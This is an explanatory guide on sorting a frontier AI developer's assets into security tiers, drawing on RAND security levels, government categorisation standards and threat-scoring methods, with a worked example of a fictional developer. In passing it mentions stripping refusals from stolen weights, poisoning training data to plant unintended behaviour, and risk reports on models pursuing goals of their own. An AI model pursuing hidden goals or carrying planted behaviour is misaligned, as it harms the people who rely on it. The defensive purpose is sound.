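# How frontier AI developers can sort their assets into protection tiers

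## What an AI developer has to protect, and why not all of it equally

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or beyond the limit of what existing models can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A developer's assets are anything it holds whose theft, leak or alteration would matter, including files that were very expensive to produce, documents, and ideas in its researchers' heads. Strict protection costs money and slows work down, so a developer has to sort its assets into protection tiers, which are classes of assets that it has decided to guard to the same standard.

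### What there is to steal

The model itself has drawn more attention than any other asset. A model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and the finished numbers, the **model weights**, hold what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the file pays none of that. To use it, the thief needs only enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent for roughly 750 words, and the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which the thief may be able to work out from the file.

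Theft also leaves the model unsupervised. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they watch for misuse by customers. But as Thiergart pointed out in *Security*, a 2025 conference talk, anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training and use the model for any purpose.

**Source code** is the set of programs that prepare the data, train the model and serve it to customers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that the codebases of leading AI companies contain up to billions of lines. A thief can read the code to learn the developer's methods, or search it for flaws that would let them break into the company's systems. Someone who can change the code unnoticed can plant a back door.

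An **algorithmic insight** is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, such as a cheaper training recipe or a way to get better answers from a finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's second study in this field, cites an estimate that such insights halved the computing work needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to run, whereas a stolen insight can't be run but can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief without those can sell the idea to someone who has them. The same insight may be in the source code, in a slide deck and in the memories of the people who found it.

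A developer's **datasets** include the text, images and other material that its models learn from. Developers often scrape this material from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so a thief could get much of it without breaking in. That is one reason RAND left it out of the 2024 study. Data that a developer paid specialists to write is more worth stealing, because the theft saves a rival that expense. An intruder who alters a dataset may do more damage than one who copies it, because a model trained on doctored examples can learn behaviour that nobody at the company intended.

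**Evaluation results** are the records of tests that a developer runs on its models, including tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. A thief could learn from them what an unreleased model can do and where its safeguards failed. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a policy on severe risks from AI, Google aims to share such results with governments in some cases, subject to confidentiality. **Strategic plans** cover release dates, chip orders, budgets and research priorities. A rival could use them to time a competing release or copy a line of research before it has produced results, and a spy could learn which team to approach next. RAND has drawn up protection scales for weights and insights but not for datasets, test results or plans, so a developer gets less outside help in grading those.

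### Five sizes of attack and five levels of defence

How much protection an asset needs depends on who is likely to attack it. By 2024 several companies had promised to secure their models in proportion to the dangers they posed, but RAND found that the companies had not yet worked out which measures this required. Its team, led by Sella Nevo, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and produced two scales. The first grades attacks by the attacker's "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. The second grades defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. RAND designed each security level to stop attacks with the same number on the first scale.

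| Attack | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
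| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the strongest states | SL5 |

An OC5 attacker has a hundred times the budget and ten times the staff of an OC4 attacker, so the last step up in defence is much larger than the numbering suggests. OC3 includes both crime syndicates and employees with a grudge. Such an employee has far less money than a syndicate but already has a badge and a password. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment.

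The scale grades operations, and one attacker can mount operations at several levels. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. When sorting its assets, a developer will therefore learn more by asking how high a file would rank among a foreign intelligence service's priorities than by asking whether the service would want it, since the service would want much of what the company holds.

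RAND is less confident about the highest security level. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" most or all of its attackers, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

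RAND also gives each level a benchmark, which is a list of sample measures. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, not laptops. At SL3, staff can access them only through software that makes copying difficult, behind two independent layers of security. SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight. RAND says these lists are guidance, not a compliance standard, and companies use the scale as guidance. For example, in its April 2026 framework, Google ties its recommended protection for weights to RAND's levels. It adopts their goals but not the sample measures, and adds its own level, "2+", between SL2 and SL3.

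### A decision about an asset, a claim about a defence

People easily confuse protection tiers with security levels because both are short numbered scales. A security level is a claim about a defence, such as that a system would probably stop a criminal gang with a million dollars. A protection tier is a decision about an asset, such as that a model's weights belong with the things the company guards most strictly. A company can hire attackers to test its defences, but the results can't show whether it chose the tier wisely, because that depends on what a thief would gain from the asset.

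RAND wrote in 2024 that its security levels do not by themselves "imply what security outcomes are required". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take the same position on their insight security levels, a parallel scale for know-how. The scale describes what a company would have to do if it wanted to keep a particular insight from a particular attacker. They leave the company to decide which insights deserve that effort, and give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

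A developer can name a security level as the standard for a tier, but it may then fall short of that standard. In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times story in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 for their weights. Eighteen months earlier, Thiergart had guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Unnamed sources and one specialist's estimate are thin evidence, but the two accounts are consistent. Whatever tier these companies have chosen for their weights, the defences around those weights would at best stop criminals, and a capable state could probably get through.

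### Why a single top tier fails

A developer cannot give everything the best protection, partly because that protection does not yet exist in a form a working AI company could use. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5 at the time, and that a model connected to the internet could not be made safe from the strongest attackers. It estimated that the missing measures might take five years to develop and install. Nevo has since argued that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority state operation. Building data centres that could do both would cost tens of billions of dollars and, in Nevo's plan, require government ownership.

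Extending that regime from weights to everything else would affect staff throughout the working day. For insights at the top level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe hardened buildings with shielding against stray signals, networks with no link to the outside world, and staff who have passed government-style vetting. Nobody works from home, travel is restricted, and there may be living quarters on site. Staff in one top-level compartment (a set of information that only named people may access) may not work in another, which is awkward because researchers in the field constantly combine ideas from different projects. Construction and accreditation alone can take years. One level down, the measures already include searches when staff leave the workspace, a duty to report personal relationships, and a ban on AI coding assistants that do not run locally.

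Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5, and so has good reason to play down the drawbacks. But Thiergart told the same audience that extreme compartmentalisation of the kind governments use would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", that US security clearances take too long for the industry, and that engineers would refuse to move to a remote site beside the data centre. Similarly, Google stops at level 2+ for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks because, it says, anything higher would bring "costs to innovation" that the risk probably does not warrant.

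The assets also differ in how people use them. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. A company can work within that limit because most of its staff can use a model without access to its weights. The same limit would be unworkable for source code that engineers edit all day, or for plans that every manager needs. If all of these were in one top tier, nearly the whole workforce would need top-tier access, and the tier could no longer limit access to a small group.

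Protecting every asset at one modest tier is no better. SL2 does not account for insiders at all, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Protecting assets unequally carries a risk, because attackers enter where the defence is weakest and may move from low-tier assets to high-tier ones. RAND recounts how the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, began with an outdated media program on an employee's personal computer. A developer can address this risk by giving every asset decent basic protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the measures at their two lowest levels match ordinary good practice and impose little burden. The developer can then reserve expensive measures for the few assets that justify them.

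A harder objection from the same study is that some of the most valuable insights are also the smallest. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that the idea behind the transformer, the design most current language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore doubt that a company can closely guard a few of its most valuable assets and relax about the rest. They propose dividing information into compartments, with stricter divisions as the stakes rise, but somebody still has to decide what is worth more. Their experts hardly disputed that high security is costly or that strong attackers call for it. They disagreed over whether a particular company's insights were worth the disruption, which has to be judged asset by asset.

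Sorting works best if the developer first lists what it holds and decides what counts as one item. It then scores each item by the harm a thief could do with it, by its uplift (how much the thief gains beyond existing abilities) and by its replaceability (how easily the thief could get the same thing legally). RAND names similar considerations for choosing a model's security level: what the model can do, whether that threatens national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable abilities are already available elsewhere. If an asset's value is competitive, the developer estimates how many months a theft would save a rival. It can then provisionally assign each kind of asset to a tier and check the combinations, since several documents that are harmless separately may reveal a secret together. After that, it fixes the number of tiers and the standard for each. It reviews the result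 periodically, because a technique that needs the strictest protection this year may appear in a rival's published paper the next.

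## Listing the assets and deciding what counts as one item

A developer can most easily start its list from its product catalogue, but the catalogue leaves out some of the most valuable assets, such as unreleased models. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it trains many exploratory versions of its models that it does not intend to release. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using one of them, Model 2, heavily for coding and other work. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that losing unreleased models would hurt the United States more than losing any others, because they include upcoming releases and the models that companies use to speed up their own research.

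The list works better if it starts from what a thief could take. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the top security level, sorts a developer's critical assets into models, research and software, inputs, and outputs. It includes inputs because an attacker could poison them, and outputs because a rival could use them to train an imitation. The draft also names the work that requires direct access to weights: training, running the model, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and research into a model's internal workings. The teams that do this work are the most likely to hold copies, so whoever compiles the list should visit them first, then search the company's storage for any other file big enough to be a model. The list should also include encryption keys and passwords, each next to whatever it unlocks.

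Each entry should record what the asset is, which other asset it came from, where every copy is, who can access it and who is responsible for it.

### What makes one item

A workable rule is to treat assets as one item if stealing any one of them would give a thief roughly the same benefit. Ten copies of a model on ten servers are one item with ten locations. A training program and a set of button icons are two items, even if engineers keep them in the same folder.

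The choice of unit affects the result because each item gets a single tier. If a developer lists all its models as one item and puts it in the top tier, it has to guard a two-year-old model as strictly as its newest one, and everyone who works on the old model needs top-tier access. If it chooses a middle tier, the newest model gets too little protection. Items can also be too small to assess individually. For example, a training run that saves the weights every hour for three months produces more than 2,000 files. Splitting an item is worthwhile only if the parts might end up in different tiers and the developer can store them separately.

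Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) names 19 released models in one appendix. Another appendix groups these, along with an unstated number of internal and customised models, into eight rows. The row for older commercial models includes some that need the company's stricter ASL-3 protections and some that do not. Anthropic built this inventory to judge how its models might cause harm, including by pursuing goals of their own, and the grouping may suit that purpose. But a company sorting models by the consequences of theft would have to divide that row.

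Groupings also go out of date. In February Anthropic put its internal-only models in one row and noted that none was more capable than its best public model. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the unreleased Model 2 was one of the two main models in the section on misalignment.

Models that a developer has already published can share one line in the asset list. RAND left them out of its 2024 study because there is no value in securing particular copies of weights that anyone can download. That reasoning applies only to theft, though. A developer that builds products on its own public model still has to make sure nobody has tampered with the copy it uses.

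### Models that share or inherit weights

In November 2026 Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model", with strong safeguards added to Fable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version used the phrase "two configurations" and mentioned another product, Claude Security, that uses the same model.

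Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges and work only while the model runs on a system that applies them. A thief who copied the weights from a server running either product would not get the classifiers and would have the equivalent of Mythos. A developer should therefore assign the tier to the weights, based on what the model can do with the fewest safeguards, rather than put Mythos in a stricter tier than Fable because fewer people may use it. Anthropic took a similar approach to testing when it assessed the overall risk of version 5.1 in its Mythos configuration.

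One name can also cover several sets of weights. Anthropic's list of past models, for example, has a single entry for versions 1.1 and 1.2 of Claude Instant, although it lists "Claude Sonnet 3.5" and "Claude Sonnet 3.5 (New)" separately. Developers can avoid this confusion by giving each set of weights its own identifier, such as a digital fingerprint calculated from the file. But even a slight change to the weights produces a new fingerprint, so the inventory entry also has to record which model the file came from.

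That record matters because many of a company's weight files derive from other files. A sensible default is to start a derived model in its parent's tier and move it only after tests show that a thief would gain clearly more or clearly less from it than from the parent. Under this default, anyone who wants looser protection has to provide the evidence.

Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training so that it doesn't lose weeks of work in a crash. A checkpoint from the first few days may be of little use to anybody, but one from the last few days may be almost as capable as the finished model. The late checkpoint may even be more useful to a thief, because developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and because many checkpoints include the extra data needed to resume training. The developer can test a handful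 of checkpoints from different stages of training, find the point at which the model becomes dangerous or valuable enough to belong in the finished model's tier, and treat every checkpoint after that point as the finished model. It can delete the checkpoints that nobody needs.

In its inventory, Anthropic assumes that fine-tuned models have capabilities "presumably similar to underlying base models". This is a reasonable basis for protection, since stealing a fine-tuned model is much the same as stealing its base model. The assumption fails if fine-tuning taught the model something dangerous, for instance from unpublished virology data, and the model then needs its own test. Some fine-tuning methods save only a small file of changes, which can have a separate entry, often in a lower tier, because it doesn't work without the base model.

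Compressed versions of a model store each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, often with only a modest loss of performance. The smaller file is harder to protect. RAND counted the size of frontier models, which run to terabytes, as an advantage for defenders because it makes copying easier to notice, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems for the same reason. If a thief could sneak out 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 200 days, and stealing the compressed version would take 50. A compressed version should therefore keep the original model's tier, and the company may need to limit outgoing data around it more tightly.

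Developers make a distilled model by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. The distilled model has its own weights, and it may or may not keep the larger model's most dangerous abilities. The Cipher Brief notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used distillation to pass the reasoning ability of its R1 model on to smaller models. Small size alone is therefore no reason to move a distilled model down a tier. It stays in the larger model's tier until someone has tested it, though many distilled models will probably move down after that.

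Developers also make versions that rarely refuse a request. Anthropic makes one when it tests each production model, because an ordinary model would refuse to take part in some biology tests and the company wants to measure the worst that could happen if someone stole the model. In one such version, it found only rare refusals, which involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights. Removing refusals takes only light fine-tuning, so the version's abilities stay close to those of the original model. A state's specialists could do the fine-tuning themselves, so stealing the altered weights instead of the ordinary ones would save them little work, but it would save a less skilled thief more. A version without refusals should therefore never rank below the original, and there is a case for ranking it above.

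### Splitting code and listing ideas

"Source code" is too broad an entry, for the same reason as "models". An app's client code, which runs on the customer's device, is already on many phones, and a patient person can reverse-engineer it. The code that trains the next model may contain years of unpublished discoveries. If both are in the same tier, either the app's designers need the same clearance as the training team or the training code is no better protected than the app. A developer can divide its code by asking what a reader would learn from each part and how much damage an intruder could do by changing it. If one repository (a shared store of code) contains both sensitive and ordinary programs, the whole repository needs the stricter tier until someone separates them.

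An algorithmic insight may be held in code, documents and people's memories, so it should be listed as one item. The entry should state the idea in a sentence or two and name every repository, document, chat channel and person that holds it. Model weights may belong in the entry too, because they can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. The insight's tier then applies to everything and everyone the entry names. A company that lists only files might put the code in a strict tier and the documentation in a looser one, and forget the people altogether. A thief would then target the documentation or try to learn the idea by talking to a researcher.

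The asset inventory is itself worth stealing, since a spy could learn from it which ideas matter and who knows them. It needs a tier at least as strict as that of its most sensitive entry, or the version that most staff see needs to use code names.

Not every insight needs an entry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, exclude public knowledge unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. They also identify properties that affect how easily an insight leaks, including its size, the number of people who need it and whether outsiders could infer it from the model's behaviour. A new prompt format may take a few sentences to pass on, while a complete training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code. These properties belong in the entry because the developer will need them to choose a tier.

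### Twelve assets of an invented developer

Larkfield is a fictional AI developer. It sells access to its flagship model through an app and has trained a stronger one that it has not yet released. A real company's inventory would be far longer, but these twelve assets include most of the difficult cases.

| Asset | What the entry covers | Links to other assets |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased frontier model | Final weights, late checkpoints and compressed copies | Larkfield trained it with the unpublished technique and the expert-written tasks |
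| Deployed flagship | The weights behind every current product, including customised versions | Parent of the version without refusals and the distilled model |
| Flagship without refusals | The weights that testers use to measure dangerous abilities | Fine-tuned from the flagship |
| Small distilled model | Its own weights, which run on modest hardware | Learned from the flagship's answers |
| Two-year-old flagship | Weights, backups and copies at partner companies | The current flagship replaced it |
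| Training codebase | The programs and settings that train new models | Contains the unpublished technique |
| App's client code | The program on customers' phones and computers | None of importance |
| Unpublished reinforcement-learning technique | A better way to train models by rewarding good answers, wherever anyone holds it | Also in the training codebase |
| Expert-written training tasks | Problems and solutions from paid specialists | Used to train the unreleased model |
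| Detailed results of biology tests | Questions, full answers and scores | Describe the unreleased model's abilities |
| Next year's compute and release plan | Chip orders, budgets and launch dates | Gives the unreleased model's launch date |
| Draft safety paper | The manuscript, its data and earlier drafts | Larkfield intends to publish it |

The version without refusals inherits the flagship's tier, but it is listed separately because a different team holds it and Larkfield may decide to guard it more strictly. The reinforcement-learning technique is also listed separately, because researchers' notes and conversations could also reveal it, and protecting the codebase would not protect those. The codebase cannot be in a lower tier than the technique as long as it contains the technique.

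### Where inventories go wrong

Developers often forget about copies of their models. At Larkfield, the old flagship might survive on a server that a partner once used for a trial, or in the folder of a researcher who has left. Developers can find such copies by searching storage for large files that match no entry in the asset list, or by checking logs for machines that loaded a model they should not have.

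A company can also forget a way of reaching a model. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (August 2026) reported that the filters had been off for eleven months, and that Anthropic had downgraded its own February verdict as a result. The failure concerned filters rather than stolen weights, but a company that records every route to a model in its inventory, including contractor routes, has a better chance of noticing that one lacks a safeguard.

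Unlabelled derivatives are harder to spot, because the file is on the list but nobody has recorded what it came from. Warning signs include an empty parent-model field or a file name like "eval-test-final-2" that means something only to the person who chose it. Even a careful document can contain labelling errors. In its February report, Anthropic introduces one version with reduced refusals as a variant of Claude Opus 4.5, but labels it Opus 4.6 in the heading above the results. In an inventory, an error like that could leave a new model's derivative with an older model's protection.

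Problems also arise when each department lists its own assets. Larkfield's researchers might list the reinforcement-learning technique and ask for strict protection, while its infrastructure team lists the codebase containing it as ordinary software. The sign of this mistake is two entries with different tiers that would give a thief the same thing. An asset that no department considers its own, such as a set of training tasks still on a supplier's computers, may not be listed at all. Larkfield can catch both problems by merging the lists before anyone assigns a tier, grouping entries by what a thief would gain, and asking suppliers what they still hold.

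## Scoring an asset by harm, uplift and replaceability

Once Larkfield has a single agreed list, it can ask of every entry how much a thief could hurt the public with it, how much it would help a rival developer, and how easily the thief could get the same thing without stealing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list similar considerations for algorithmic insights: whether an insight could enable harmful capabilities, the state of competition, and how likely others are to discover it independently. They do not try to measure any of these, so a developer has to build its own scale.

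A five-step scale, from 0 to 4, is enough for most purposes. Each step needs an anchor, a fixed example that scorers can compare an asset with. The table lists suggested anchors for the first two criteria.

| Score | Public harm if stolen | Uplift to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect outside the company. Example: the app's client code | Nothing a rival could build with. Example: the office seating plan |
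| 1 | Nuisance, or small losses that people can recover. Example: a model that writes slightly better spam | Saves a few days' work. Example: a tool that draws charts of training runs |
| 2 | Serious losses for many people, but no deaths. Example: customers' private conversations with the app | Saves a small team a few months. Example: the app's client code |
| 3 | Some deaths, or a vital service out of action for days. Example: a model that lets ordinary criminals shut down a hospital's network | Saves a large team much of a year. Example: full records of which training experiments failed, and why |
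| 4 | Mass deaths or lasting damage to a country. Example: tested instructions for making a pandemic pathogen | Lets a rival match or overtake the developer's best model. Example: the weights of a model stronger than any on the market |

Both scores assume that the theft has succeeded, because even an unlikely theft can be catastrophic. The chance of a break-in matters when the developer chooses its defences. The harm score counts only public harm, so it excludes fines and embarrassment for the company. The uplift score is deliberately rough, and for the most valuable assets a developer can replace it with an estimate of lead time in months.

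### What the thief could get anyway

Unlike a high score for harm or uplift, a high replaceability score is a reason to protect an asset less. A thief gains little from stealing something that is already freely available, however dangerous or useful it is. Replaceability should therefore cap the harm and uplift scores.

| Replaceability | Meaning and example | Ceiling on harm and uplift |
|---|---|---|
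| 0 | Nobody could get it legally for years. Example: a model far ahead of anything available | None |
| 1 | The best-funded rivals could reproduce it in a year or more. Example: a technique that took hundreds of failed experiments to find | None |
| 2 | A capable team could reproduce it in a few months. Example: the app's client code, by taking apart the copy on a phone | 3 |
| 3 | A close substitute is free or cheap. Example: an old model that free ones nearly match | 1 |
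| 4 | The same thing is free. Example: a published paper | 0 |

Capping the uplift score makes more sense than subtracting points from it, because a thief can't gain more than the gap between the asset and its best substitute. Suppose Larkfield's two-year-old flagship scored 3 for uplift when it was new, and models anyone can download now do nearly everything it does. Its replaceability is 3, which caps its uplift at 1. An asset that never scored above 1 for uplift would keep its score.

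Google reasons similarly when deciding whether to release a model. If other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the extra risk from its own release "likely low". Safeguards matter for theft too. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests is a poor substitute for stolen weights, because a thief can strip the refusals from them. A chatbot's provider can also withdraw it, which is impossible for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A downloadable substitute therefore justifies a bigger discount than an equally capable model that people can only use through a company's website.

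A developer scoring an asset's replaceability should not count secret equivalents at other companies, because a thief can't get those legally either. If three developers each hold an unreleased model of similar strength, and each treats the other two as substitutes, all three will wrongly conclude that their own model is hardly worth guarding.

Replaceability also depends on who the thief is. A rival with good engineers might reproduce in months a technique that a terrorist group could not reproduce in ten years. Where the answers differ, Larkfield should judge replaceability separately for each score, considering the people who might do harm for the harm score and a rival developer for the uplift score. Otherwise, a developer could underrate a dangerous asset because a well-staffed laboratory would not need to steal it.

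### Whether a thief could use it, and whether the loss is permanent

Two further questions can help to score an asset that falls between two steps. The first is whether the likely thief has the chips, data and skilled staff to use it. Training a model from scratch takes a data centre, but techniques for improving a finished model need much less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some are cheap and simple enough for a small team, or even one person, to apply to a public model. If Larkfield can't decide between 2 and 3 for two techniques, the one that works on an ordinary rented server is the stronger candidate for a 3.

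The score should also reflect whether the company could undo the loss. It can change a stolen password in minutes, and a stolen release plan loses most of its value on launch day. But it can't take back copied weights or an idea that a rival has learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some ideas give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon something better replaces them and somebody else finds them. If a loss is permanent and the advantage is long-lasting, that is a reason to choose the higher of two scores.

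### When alteration is worse than theft

The discussion so far covers intruders who copy an asset, but one who secretly changes the original can do much more or less damage. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), a US government standard usually called FIPS 199, rates information separately for confidentiality (the harm if outsiders read it), integrity (the harm if someone changes or destroys it) and availability (the harm if people can't get at it). Each rating is low, moderate or high.

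An asset's ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability can differ widely. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's managers see no harm in outsiders reading the sensor data its control system collects, but they rate the data's integrity and availability high. In another, an organisation's public web pages need no confidentiality but have a moderate rating for integrity.

Larkfield's client code is a similar case. Stealing it would harm nobody outside the company, so theft scores 0 for harm. But the code runs on customers' phones, and an intruder who added malicious code to the next update could spy on every customer, so alteration might score 2 or 3. The biology test results are dangerous both if stolen and if altered. A thief could misuse the answers, and someone who secretly lowered the scores could lead Larkfield to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

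Each asset therefore needs a separate score for harm if altered. The replaceability ceiling does not apply to this score, because tampering with a freely available model can hurt the people who rely on that copy. Google's framework lists both theft and unauthorised modification of weights, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal with integrity only where it affects secrecy, so a company can't rely on their levels to protect a technique or its code from sabotage.

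### Taking the highest score or the average

A developer has to combine harm and uplift into a single score for theft, either by taking the higher of the two or by averaging them. The table shows the results of both methods for two of Larkfield's assets and, for comparison, an imaginary asset with middling harm and uplift.

| Asset | Harm | Uplift | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed results of biology tests | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
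| An asset with middling scores | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| App's client code | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The biology results score 4 for harm because the model's full answers may include working instructions. They score 0 for uplift because a rival couldn't use them to build a better model. Their replaceability is low for anyone who would misuse them, so no ceiling applies. The client code scores 2 for replaceability, and the ceiling of 3 leaves its uplift unchanged.

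Averaging the scores puts the biology results level with the middling asset. If Larkfield reserved its strictest tier for scores of 3 and above, the biology results would fall outside it because they are useless to a competitor, even though they may amount to instructions for a pathogen. Adding another criterion on which they scored 0 would lower their average to 1.3, although they would be just as dangerous and their highest score would still be 4.

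Averaging has also concealed serious dangers in practice. In *Prioritization of Threats Using the k/m Algebra*, Venkataraman and Harrison examined DREAD, a method Microsoft used to rank threats to its software. It rates each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and averages the five ratings. In a published set of six threats, one had the maximum damage rating but low ratings on three other attributes. It averaged 5, the lowest of the six, while a threat with a damage rating of 6 averaged 7.6.

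Venkataraman and Harrison also object to averaging the ratings, because they form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without fixing the distance between them. A harm score of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 3 to 4 may be far larger than the step from 0 to 1. An average treats all the steps as equal. A median is valid on an ordinal scale, but the median of only two scores equals their average.

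Taking the highest score avoids that problem, since it uses only the order of the scores. FIPS 199 calls the result the "high water mark". If a government computer system holds several types of information, it takes the highest rating for confidentiality, and likewise for integrity and availability. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, then takes the highest of those three ratings as the system's overall level.

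A developer should apply the highest-score rule only to criteria that could each justify strict protection on their own. DREAD's criteria don't all meet this test, because they cover how easy an attack is to discover or repeat as well as its consequences, and an attack that does no damage is not a concern however easy it is. All six threats in the DREAD example had at least one rating of 10, so taking the highest would have given them all the same score. Harm and uplift do meet the test, provided the company accepts that an asset scoring 4 for harm deserves as much protection as one scoring 4 for uplift. Replaceability does not, which is another reason to use it as a ceiling.

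The rule also treats an asset that scores 4 and 0 the same as one that scores 4 and 4. That is acceptable for choosing a tier, but less helpful when a security team has to decide which asset to deal with first. Venkataraman and Harrison's own method counts how many times an item receives each rating and compares the counts, which would put the asset with two 4s first. They had not yet shown that it ranks threats better than DREAD does, but it is a sensible way to break ties.

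A more practical objection comes from the US government's Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which covers the government's most sensitive systems. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) rejects the last step in FIPS 200 and keeps the three ratings separate. CNSS argues that this lets agencies match protective measures to needs more precisely and make fewer adjustments afterwards. If Larkfield merged its client code's theft score of 2 with its alteration score of 3, the resulting 3 might lead it to spend money hiding code that is already on its customers' phones, when the code needs strict control over who can change it.

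NIST merges the ratings on the grounds that a failure of one kind usually leads to the others. An intruder who steals an administrator's password can often both read and change files. Larkfield can allow for this by keeping the asset's two scores separate and using the higher one for any password or account that permits both reading and changing the asset. The theft score is still the higher of harm and uplift.

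### How consistently people classify things

The method depends on people giving similar scores to similar assets, and the evidence on that is discouraging. The closest large study concerns software flaws, which security staff rate with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS turns eight judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated some very common kinds of flaw inconsistently. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of this group gave different severity ratings than before.

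Two smaller studies measured how consistently people classify information. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), two attorneys labelled 447 paragraphs for a study of a legal privilege that lets agencies withhold records of their internal deliberations. They agreed on 372, or 83%. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often use a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The attorneys' kappa was 0.67. Agreement was lower in *Sensitive Information Detection* (2020), where three people marked 1,073 sentences from documents in litigation against the chemical company Monsanto as sensitive or not. They had attended an introductory workshop, but all three agreed on only 66% of the sentences, and their kappa was 0.33.

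A developer should expect scorers working alone to differ by a step quite often. None of the people in these studies were scoring an AI developer's assets, but those in the second and third studies had to choose between only two labels, which should be easier than choosing among five.

Owners can also bias the scores. Larkfield's research team may give its technique a 4 because a high score looks like recognition, or a 2 because the strictest tier would slow its work. Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* notes that people also tend to underestimate how easily others will discover flaws in their products. The highest-score rule makes exaggeration more effective, because a single inflated 4 is enough to move an asset to a stricter tier, whereas an average would dilute it.

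The numbers can also make this guesswork look like measurement. The same blog post asks how a damage rating of 6 differs from a 7, since that difference determines whether a flaw gets fixed if a company fixes everything above 6.5. Microsoft eventually replaced DREAD with a "bug bar", a list that sets the severity of a flaw by its type. Google concedes that its assessments of dangerous capabilities will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

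### Getting more reliable scores

These weaknesses are a reason to score more carefully, since dropping the scores would not remove them. A committee that sorts assets by discussion alone makes the same judgements, but nobody can check them afterwards. About 85% of the users Wunder and colleagues surveyed considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

Written anchors are the obvious first remedy. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Industry Data Classification Framework* (2026) includes a sample table that rates several kinds of damage on five levels. For stolen intellectual property, the levels range from the exposure of non-sensitive material to a loss so severe that the business may fail. Scorers could still disagree, because the table separates "moderately valuable" from "high-value" property without defining either. Anchors that name a particular asset, as Larkfield's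 do, are easier to apply. Anchors should also appear on the scoring form. In the CVSS survey, 30% of users had never read the documentation, and inconsistent ratings had more to do with unclear questions than with the scorer's experience.

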